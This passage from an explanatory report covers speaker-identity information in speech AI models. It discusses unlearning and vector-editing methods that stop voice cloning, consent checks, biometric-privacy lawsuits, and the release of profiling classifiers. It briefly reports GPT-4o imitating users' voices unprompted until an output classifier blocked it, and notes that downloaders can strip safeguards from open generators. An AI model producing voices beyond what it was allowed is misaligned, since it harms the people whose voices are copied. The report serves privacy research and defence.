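| Remedy | Best case | Main weakness | What knowledge of internals adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding audio | An assistant that needs only the words | Cues that could protect the speaker disappear too | A check on any vectors that the system stores |
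| Training to refuse | Direct requests to name a speaker, in a system that needs sound for other reasons | The model may still use the voice without being asked | Evidence of what the model could still reveal |
| Limiting features inside the model | A pronunciation tutor that does not need to know who is speaking | Removing one trait may damage others that the task needs | A guide to what to remove and a test of whether it has gone |

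Withholding audio is the strongest remedy where the task allows it. It suits the promotion adviser, although the candidates' word choice could still affect the outcome. A pipeline that withholds audio could still account for children by running a separate detector on the recording and passing the model a note when the speaker sounds like a child. This would follow the least-privilege principle, with one exception for safety. The text models' 92.5% result suggests that they would use such a note well, but the note in that test was always true, and a real detector would sometimes mistake a woman with a high voice for a child. The detector would also infer every speaker's age group, even if the pipeline passed on nothing else about the voice.

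Refusal training keeps the sound available for uses that need it. A simple instruction can also help. Wang, Lin and colleagues told six models to avoid speculating about personal attributes, and mean refusals rose from 28% to 99.9% for income and from 1% to 32% for age, but stayed at 0.9% for gender. Refusals can also interfere with permitted uses. After training, GPT-4o still correctly handled only 83% of permitted requests to identify the source of famous quotations. Refusal also doesn't help a woman whose voice lowers her chance of promotion, because nobody asks the model to state her gender.

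Limiting features inside the model would address both problems if it worked. To that end, He and colleagues propose research on architectures that control which audio information passes further into the model, and HearSay calls for removing identity in the encoder. The text bottleneck that Mohebbi and colleagues trained gives some reason for hope, since it hid known speakers with little loss in transcription. But a model that teaches pronunciation has to keep the learner's accent, which narrows down who the learner is.

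Removing the learner's identity from the vectors is the remedy that depends most on inspection, because a company cannot tell from a tutor's corrections whether the identity is still there. According to Luo and colleagues, researchers have studied attacks more than defences of any kind, and existing defences are limited and reactive.

### Why a voice generator must represent the speaker

Voice cloning requires speaker information because its purpose is to reproduce a particular person's voice. A *zero-shot* speech generator can imitate a person who was never in its training data, often from about three seconds of speech. Meta's VoiceBox learns to do this by filling gaps in recordings. During training, the model receives the full text of a recording and the audio on either side of a hidden section, then generates the missing audio. It can do so accurately only if it continues in the same voice.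 To clone a voice, a user supplies a short recording and new text, and the model generates the new words as if they were a missing part of that recording.

A generator without speaker information could still read text aloud, but not in a voice the user chose. Developers who want to let users clone the voices of people who consent therefore have to block cloning without consent.

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that leaving someone's recordings out of the training data barely protects them from imitation. The researchers trained VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of speech from roughly 7,000 speakers and chose ten of them to protect. They measured imitation with a speaker-recognition model that scores how similar two voices are. Two real recordings of the same person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of different people scored 0.09. The original generator's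 imitations of the ten scored 0.708. A new model trained from scratch without these people still scored 0.687, because it had learned how to copy voices in general.

### Making a generator unable to imitate chosen people

*Speaker identity unlearning* tries to remove a generator's ability to imitate particular people while leaving it able to imitate others. Kim and colleagues' best method uses the original generator as a teacher:

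1. The teacher reads a text without any voice sample. It then speaks in a voice that varies from one attempt to the next.
2. The new model receives the same text together with a recording of a protected person, and learns to produce the teacher's random voice.
3. For everyone else, the new model continues to learn ordinary imitation.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks:

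total error = 0.2 × error for other speakers + 0.8 × error for protected speakers

It matters that the voice is random, because if the model always raised a protected person's pitch by the same amount, anyone could lower it again and recover her voice.

This method reduced the similarity score for the ten people from 0.708 to 0.169, about the score expected for two different speakers. Twenty-five listeners rated the resemblance at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44. Other speakers' scores fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. The method also worked for someone not in the original training data, but it requires recordings of each person and more training for each new group of requests.

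Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, avoid retraining by changing the generator's internal activity as it speaks. They first run recordings of 30 other people through the generator F5-TTS and average the resulting vectors at each layer and each step of generation. They then subtract this average from the vectors for the person who has opted out, which gives a direction for what is distinctive about her. During generation, the software removes that direction:

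new vector = x − 1.2 × (x · s) s

Here x is the current vector and s is the person's direction, scaled to length one. A factor of 1 would remove the component entirely, and 1.2 goes slightly further. The software applies this change only at the layers and steps where the person's vectors differ most from the average. The method needs only one recording, and the generator works as before for everyone else.

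| Method | Generator | Similarity for protected people | Similarity for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without their recordings | VoiceBox | 0.708 → 0.687 | 0.649 → 0.643 |
| Guided retraining | VoiceBox | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| Guided retraining, repeated by Lee, Shin and Lee | F5-TTS | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
| Changing vectors during generation | F5-TTS | 0.657 → 0.477 | 0.678, unchanged |

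The two generators' scores come from different speaker-recognition models, so only changes within a row can be compared. Even so, guided retraining was much less effective when Lee, Shin and Lee repeated it on F5-TTS. That may be due to a difference between the generators or a weakness in their version, and it isn't safe to assume that the 2025 result holds for other systems until someone else repeats the test. Lee, Shin and Lee's own method leaves a good deal of resemblance. For people outside the training data, it lowered the score from 0.668 to 0.488, while the word error rate rose from 2.0% to 3.3%.

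The service may not need to change the vectors at all. It already has to store speaker embeddings of everyone who has opted out and recognise their voices in the samples users upload. When it finds a match, it could refuse to produce any speech, which would protect the person completely. Changing the vectors makes more sense for a service that must return some speech. Either way, people have to hand over a voiceprint to stop others from copying their voice.

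Similar voices are a problem for every version of the idea. Kim and colleagues worry that protecting one person could stop someone who sounds like her from using the technology. In their tests, the retrained model still imitated people who sounded like a protected speaker almost as well as before, scoring 0.622 compared with 0.637. Protecting many more people would make the model more likely to confuse similar voices.

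### What knowledge of the internals contributed

Lee, Shin and Lee's method is a rare case of a safeguard shaped directly by research on where models keep speaker information. They change the output of the generator's feed-forward layers, the parts of a Transformer that process each frame's vector separately. They chose these layers partly because of Lin, Cheng and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*.

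Lin, Cheng and colleagues looked for artificial neurons whose activity followed broad classes of speech sounds or voices, then removed most of the others. In wav2vec 2.0, ordinary pruning reduced speaker-identification accuracy from 75.2% to 63.4%. Pruning to the same size while keeping the selected neurons left it at 70.7%. This suggests that the selected neurons matter for recognising speakers, but it does not show where the model represents each person's identity. The two voice classes corresponded largely to men and women, and in a separate test, keeping the neurons tied to speech sounds helped speaker identification slightly more than keeping those tied to voices. The models were also encoders, which do not generate speech, so Lee, Shin and Lee could use the finding as a guide to where to look in F5-TTS but could not assume it would hold there.

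Inspecting F5-TTS to choose which layers to change made the speech clearer for protected people from the training data, with almost the same protection. Changing every layer gave a similarity of 0.462 and a word error rate of 3.7%, while choosing layers by how far the person's vectors differed from the average gave 0.477 and 3.3%. For people outside the training data, the choice made practically no difference. Kim and colleagues did not need to inspect the generator's internals for guided retraining, only to know that it produces random voices when it has no sample to copy.

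### Consent checks, fixed voices and watermarks

Other safeguards require even less knowledge of the generator. A service can ask for proof that the person in a voice sample agrees to be cloned, for example by having her read a new sentence and comparing that recording with the sample. Unlike unlearning, which protects only people who have asked for it, this protects people who have never heard of the service. The check must reject recordings in which another company's clone of her voice reads the sentence.

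A service that does not need to offer voice cloning can avoid the problem by using only fixed voices. OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to speak only in voices it had created with actors. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked, so OpenAI added a classifier that compares the output with the approved voice and stops the conversation if they differ. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. Because it checks the finished audio, OpenAI did not need to find out why the model imitated users.

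Consent checks and output classifiers protect people only while the company runs the generator. Someone who downloads a generator can leave both out, and can also switch off Lee, Shin and Lee's changes to the vectors. Guided retraining is harder to remove because the protection is part of the model's weights, although a determined user could probably train the missing voice back in.

Watermarks are hidden signals that mark speech as synthetic. They can only verify or trace speech after a generator has produced it, as Lee, Shin and Lee point out. A voice actor who hears her clone in an advertisement could use a watermark to show that the recording is artificial and perhaps which service made it. A man who gets a call asking for money in a clone of his daughter's voice would need his phone to detect the watermark before he pays.

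## Who can act on the findings, and who can misuse them

Step 5 of the argument is that people who could prevent harm act on what inspection finds. Hiding a speaker's identity costs money and often reduces accuracy, and a company may gain nothing from it unless its customers, a regulator or a court demands it. People who want to profile speakers don't need outside pressure, because they can use a published classifier immediately.

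### Why developers rarely act on a probe

None of the studies discussed so far documents a company changing a released speech system because a probe found speaker information in it. The safeguards companies have described respond to what users can do with a system. OpenAI added its voice-matching classifier to GPT-4o after the model had imitated users' voices. NVIDIA released its PersonaPlex model in January 2026 with a limit of 18 fixed voices, according to Loevy & Loevy's *NVIDIA BIPA Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company. The clearest response to inspection changed how researchers test anonymizers rather than any product. The organisers of the VoicePrivacy Challenge adopted a stronger standard attacker after other teams had built better attacks.

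One reason is that developers can seldom learn from a probe what to repair. Bourrel and colleagues tested whether a probe at least shows where to intervene, by comparing how well it worked at each layer with how much steering at that layer reduced errors. For gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, or practically none. The probe worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the two best layers were adjacent. Developers cannot know in advance which pattern a new model will follow, so they have to test every layer.

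Publishing a measurement also carries a legal risk. In Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs use Meta's research papers to argue that its speech generators store voiceprints. The complaint against NVIDIA also cites the company's published research. The Illinois law behind both suits sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A company that measures speaker information and then ships the model unchanged may therefore owe more than one that never measured it.

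Not looking for speaker information gives a company only limited legal protection, because plaintiffs can demand documents and testimony once a case is under way. But the wish for legal protection may help explain why companies with closed models often test for voice inference without releasing the tests, as He and colleagues complain. Requiring every developer to publish the same measurements would at least stop the candid ones from standing out.

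### What deployers can find out

A bank that wants to store an encoder's vectors needs to know how often an attacker could recognise its customers from them. This rate should be measured on people who weren't in the encoder's training data, and reported with the layer the vectors come from and the number of recordings the attacker has. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4o and GPT-Live-1 don't include this kind of figure. At most they report how often a model refused to identify a voice, which can help a company choose an assistant but not decide what to store.

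With an open model, the bank can do the measurement itself. Bourrel and colleagues' probes were single linear layers, trained on vectors from public models and recordings that anyone can download. With a closed model that takes in audio and returns text, the bank never sees the vectors, so it has to rely on the supplier's word or on a contract that forbids the supplier to keep them.

Lawyers have begun advising deployers to check their software for voiceprints. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, advice to employers from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, recommends auditing voice software for speaker identification and checking whether outside vendors create voiceprints on the employer's behalf. Deployers have reason to follow this advice, because the company that answers the phone may be the one sued, as in the case Robert (2026) describes in *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection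 of customers’ voice prints*. The recommended audit can catch a feature that labels speakers, but it can easily miss a transcription model whose vectors happen to identify them, unless someone also probes the vectors for speaker information.

A company can also respond by keeping a product out of a state. The plaintiffs allege that Meta does not offer AI voice translation for its short Reels videos in Illinois or Texas, which both have biometric laws covering voiceprints. If so, the laws affected where Meta offers the feature but did not change the underlying model.

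### When a vector becomes a voiceprint

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) comes closer than any other law to regulating what a system holds. Before a private company collects a biometric identifier, it must tell the person in writing why it is collecting the identifier and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a policy on keeping and destroying the data. There are many cases because people can sue without waiting for a regulator. In 2024 Illinois limited damages to one award per person for each method of collection, and in 2026 a federal appeals court decided that the limit also applies to earlier violations, according to Mondaq's *From Timeclocks to AI Notetakers*.

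The act lists voiceprints among its biometric identifiers but doesn't define the word, as Biometric Update's *Analyzing BIPA's newest class action trend* points out. A speaker embedding that a bank uses for login is easy to classify because its whole purpose is to identify someone, but the vectors that a transcription model computes while producing a transcript are much harder.

Plaintiffs have tried several legal theories. Amazon's Alexa has an optional feature, Voice ID, that recognises users after they read phrases aloud. *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025), a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, discusses the ruling that let more than a million of these users sue together. Paul Hastings' *Double Trouble* describes suits against Fireflies.ai and Otter.ai, which transcribe meetings and attribute each statement to a speaker. Richards (2026) reports a similar claim about Zoom's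 AI Companion in *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent*.

| Defendant and service | What the plaintiffs call a voiceprint | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alexa Voice ID | A profile that users create by reading phrases aloud | Class action approved in 2025; mediation planned for October 2026 |
| Apple, Siri | Vectors that Siri computes from every request | Class action approved in January 2026 |
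| Meta, Facebook and Messenger | Data from voice messages that Meta could link to a user | Judge refused to end the case in May 2026; Meta sought an early appeal |
| Fireflies.ai, Otter.ai and Zoom | Data that attributes speech in a meeting to a person | Complaints filed |
| Apple, Meta and seven other companies | The embeddings and parameters of models trained on public recordings | Complaints filed in May 2026 |

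The Siri case comes closest to treating an internal vector as a voiceprint. According to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026), Siri's speech recognition computes "feature vectors" that can identify a speaker from every request by every user. Apple argued that Siri is optional and that its speech recognition had changed. The judge replied that Siri computed such vectors for all its users in the same way, so they could sue together. Apple estimates that it had between 2.6 and 3.9 million Siri users in Illinois, so $1,000 for each would come to at least $2.6 billion.

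The judge did not decide whether Apple broke the law. If the plaintiffs win, the outcome could affect many products besides Siri, because most transcription models also compute vectors from which a probe can identify speakers. A company that offers ordinary dictation in Illinois might then need written consent from its users.

In the Facebook and Messenger case, Meta said it had only voice recordings and had never used them to identify the plaintiff. Judge Susan Illston ruled against Meta in May 2026, in a decision unsealed in June (MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026)). According to Barnes & Thornburg, she wrote that it did not matter whether Meta had identified the plaintiff, because "BIPA applies if it could." She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. Meta wants an appeals court to decide whether the ability to identify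 speakers can make audio biometric if Meta never used that ability (MLex's *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal in US case* (2026)).

Under Illston's reading, a probe result bears directly on the legal question, since it shows what someone could learn from the vectors. It would not settle the question alone, because a probe that distinguishes 40 volunteers does not show that a company can attach a name to a stranger's voice. The evidence against Meta concerned its ability to connect a recording with a user through account records and statistical matching.

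### Whether a trained model contains the voices it learned from

In nine complaints filed in May 2026, journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators from Illinois argue that Meta's speech generators hold their voiceprints in the models' parameters, so nobody could delete the voiceprints without changing the product. They want the court to make Meta destroy the models or retrain them without their recordings.

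The plaintiffs are right that a model could not imitate a speaker from two seconds of audio unless it had learned to represent speaker identity. But they also treat the ability to sound like a particular person as the sign that a model has extracted voiceprints, and an experiment described earlier weakens that inference. When Kim and colleagues trained Meta's VoiceBox design without the recordings of ten people, the model imitated those people almost as well as before. A model that can copy the narrator Lindsey Dorcus, one of the plaintiffs, may never have processed her audiobooks, and retraining without them would do little to stop the copying. The plaintiffs could still win on the collection of their recordings, because taking a voiceprint without consent breaks the law whatever the model can do afterwards.

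He and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a model's internal representations are voiceprints and what counts as collecting biometric data during training. They also mention a 2024 case that Facebook won, in which the court warned against "extraordinary burdens on businesses". Facebook would have had to seek consent from everyone who appeared in any uploaded photograph. Developers who train on millions of voices could make the same argument.

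The plaintiffs reply that these companies obtain consent when it suits them. Meta licensed the voices of Judi Dench and other celebrities, and Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) says that anyone who creates a custom voice with Google's tools must record a statement of consent. In both cases, the company can easily find the speakers. In the complaint against Meta, the plaintiffs themselves say that contacting every speaker in the training data would have limited the speed and scale of development.

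### Laws that depend on use

European law depends more on purpose. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts the processing of "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". A company usually needs explicit consent or another listed exception. A bank's voiceprints clearly fall under this rule. A captioning company's vectors may not, even if a probe can identify the speaker from them, because the company processes them to produce text. The vectors may still be personal data under the GDPR's general rules. Article 9 also restricts the processing of data about health and ethnic origin, so the captioning company would need one of the exceptions to start screening speakers for Parkinson's disease.

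The EU AI Act has banned certain uses since February 2025. It bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, even if the software is accurate and treats everyone alike, unless it is used for medical or safety reasons. It also bans software that uses biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. Age, sex and health are not on that list, so a call centre that sorted its customers by age would not break this rule. The act classes other systems that sort people by protected traits as high-risk and attaches duties to them. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

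He and his colleagues doubt that the emotion ban will be easy to enforce, partly because it is unclear whether a model's provider or its customer must prevent the banned use. Many benchmarks for audio models also reward correct emotion detection, which encourages developers to build an ability that the law forbids some of their customers to use.

American employment law regulates employers' decisions. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer may not treat workers differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. He and colleagues cite a 2024 case against Workday, which makes hiring software, in which a federal court accepted that a vendor could be liable as the employer's agent. A developer whose model gives women's voices lower scores might therefore be liable, even though another company made the hiring decision.

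| Rule | What triggers it | What a probe can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois BIPA | Collecting or holding a voiceprint; in one judge's view, being able to identify the speaker | Evidence that the vectors can identify people |
| GDPR, Article 9, on biometric data | Processing it in order to identify someone | Evidence that identification is possible, but not of its purpose |
| AI Act, emotion ban | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Little, because the use decides the matter |
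| AI Act, ban on sorting people | Inferring a listed trait, such as religion, from biometric data | Evidence that the software could do it |
| Title VII | Unequal treatment of workers | A reason to test decisions, but no proof of bias |

In Illinois, a finding about speaker identity has much more legal force than one about age or accent, because the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) protects people against identification, not profiling. Regulators can also act on voiceprints without a private lawsuit. Google paid Texas to settle claims that it had captured voiceprints and face data through Google Photos and Google Assistant. According to the complaint against Google, this was the second-largest privacy settlement any state has obtained.

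### What the people recorded can learn and contest

Alexa users who enrolled in Voice ID remember reading the phrases aloud, but people recorded by someone else's software may know nothing about it. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes the case of Katelin Cruz, whose voice Fireflies.ai recorded during a nonprofit's meeting. She alleges that the tool had no public policy on how long it keeps voiceprints.

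People whose recordings may have trained a model have the least information to act on. Apple's lawyers object that the Illinois plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet" (The American Bazaar, *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training*, 2026). The plaintiffs can hardly allege more, because only the companies have complete records of what they used. The plaintiffs are asking the court to make Meta identify its sources.

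Probing would not help them much. Speech models are good at separating the voices of people they were not trained on, so a probe that picks out Carol Marin, a Chicago journalist and another of the plaintiffs, does not show that the model learned from her broadcasts. Records would help more. In *When a voice becomes data*, Yelovets says the practical question is whether an organisation can show how a person's voice entered its systems, moved through them and left.

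Europeans have a right to ask a company whether it processes data about them and to receive a copy. In some circumstances they can also object or have the data deleted. But if a company cannot tell whose voice a vector came from, it need not answer such a request unless the person provides identifying information, which in practice might be another voice sample. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta gave European users a way to object to AI training on their public posts but offered Americans nothing comparable.

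Users may also have given up their claims by accepting a company's terms. A federal judge in California dismissed a different voiceprint suit against Meta because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened an account (Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). The Illinois plaintiffs argue that general terms of service cannot replace the advance written release that BIPA requires, and that people without accounts never accepted any terms.

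### Two sets of classifiers and their licences

*Vox-Profile* provides classifiers for a speaker's sex, age group, accent, emotion, voice quality and disfluencies, such as repeated sounds. Its best single model classifies sex correctly 98% of the time and accent, from 16 categories, 76% of the time.

The researchers had a protective use in mind, which was checking whether transcription systems fail some groups of speakers. Nobody can do this with the many speech collections that lack information about their speakers. To test whether predicted labels could fill the gap, the researchers ran their accent classifier on a collection with known accents and kept only its confident predictions. The predicted labels showed the same pattern as the true ones, with fewer transcription errors for North American speakers than for British and Irish ones. The researchers also used the classifiers to test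 software that converts one voice into another, and found that one system left the original speaker's accent largely intact.

*ChildVox* covers the sounds that children make from birth to school age, including heart murmurs, crying, babbling and speech. One of its classifiers judges whether a child pronounces "r" correctly. The researchers argue that transcription misses much of how children communicate, especially children who have a speech disorder or do not yet speak. They hope their models will help track development and support early screening.

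Both projects use Responsible AI Licences, which let people download a model on condition that they avoid certain uses. The licences for most Vox-Profile models prohibit surveillance and discrimination. ChildVox planned to release most of its models under such licences, and its terms also prohibit diagnosis and commercial use.

The Vox-Profile licence forbids using the models to "detect or infer any legally protected class or aspect of any person". Sex and age are protected characteristics in American employment law, so a literal reading would rule out two of the main classifiers, along with the fairness checks the researchers recommend. Other terms may narrow the clause. If they don't, a hospital's lawyers might forbid an audit that would have helped patients, while a data broker that ignores licences keeps using the models.

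A licence may restrain companies that fear lawsuits, but someone has to discover the misuse before anyone can sue. An insurer that runs an age classifier on recorded calls leaves no trace visible to outsiders, and a university laboratory is unlikely to have the means to investigate. The licence also can't stop anyone from training a similar classifier on the same public recordings.

### How much a misuser gains

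Vox-Profile compares its models with earlier public ones, which gives a rough idea of how much the release adds to what people could already do. The figures are shares of correct answers.

| Trait and test collection | Earlier public classifier | Vox-Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, TIMIT | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Age group, VoxCeleb | 74.9% | 75.6% |
| Accent, VCTK | 66.3% | 72.6% |
| Accent, British Isles | 69.4% | 83.9% |

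Someone who wanted to profile callers by sex or age would gain almost no accuracy. The gains for accent are larger, though part of the British Isles gain may come from training on recordings of the same kind. Accent is also more sensitive, because it can indicate where a person or their family comes from.

A misuser could also train a simple probe instead of downloading a classifier, but the probe would predict accent and age much less accurately than gender. Vox-Profile therefore saves a misuser the most effort on accent and age. It also packages many traits together, and traits that reveal little on their own can identify one person when combined.

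ChildVox probably adds more to what a misuser could do. It reports that its models did better on all five tasks than Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had no special training for them. On the pronunciation of "r", the best specialised encoder had a macro-F1 of 0.84, against 0.70 for Gemini. On the emotional sounds of people who speak little or not at all, the scores were 0.50 and 0.22 respectively. A company that wanted to sort children by signs of a speech disorder could not simply ask a general model. It could train its own classifier on the public recordings, but downloading one would take less expertise and time.

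Some of the classifiers would mislead anyone who used them. On one collection of infant cries, the six encoders in the main comparison had macro-F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.33 for classifying the cause as hunger, loneliness or discomfort, while guessing scores up to 0.33. A firm that turned such a model into an app for parents would be selling predictions no better than guesses, so the ban on commercial use is sensible.

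### Evidence that would settle the matter

To measure how much Vox-Profile helps attackers, researchers could ask people with no background in speech technology to build an accent classifier in a week. Half would have Vox-Profile and half would have only the older public tools, and all the classifiers would be tested on the same new speakers. If the two groups did about equally well, releasing the models would have done speakers little harm. A large difference would be a reason to give the models only to approved auditors and publish the measurements for everyone else.

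The gain to defenders is harder to measure, because a published finding helps speakers only after a company acts on it. Good evidence would be a dated record of a developer that learned of a leak, changed a released model, and showed that the best available attack on strangers succeeded less often. For fairness, good evidence would be a record of a transcription service that used predicted accent labels to find a gap between accents, then reduced it for real users. Records of misuse, such as a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation that names a published classifier as the tool, matter just as much.

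On present evidence, publishing measurements seems likely to help speakers more than it harms them, because attackers could easily find out most of the same information themselves, while courts and customers gain something to ask about. The same is probably true for classifiers of sex and, less certainly, of age. For accent and children's speech, publishing could do either more good or more harm, so researchers have good reason to run the experiment on attackers before they release the next model.
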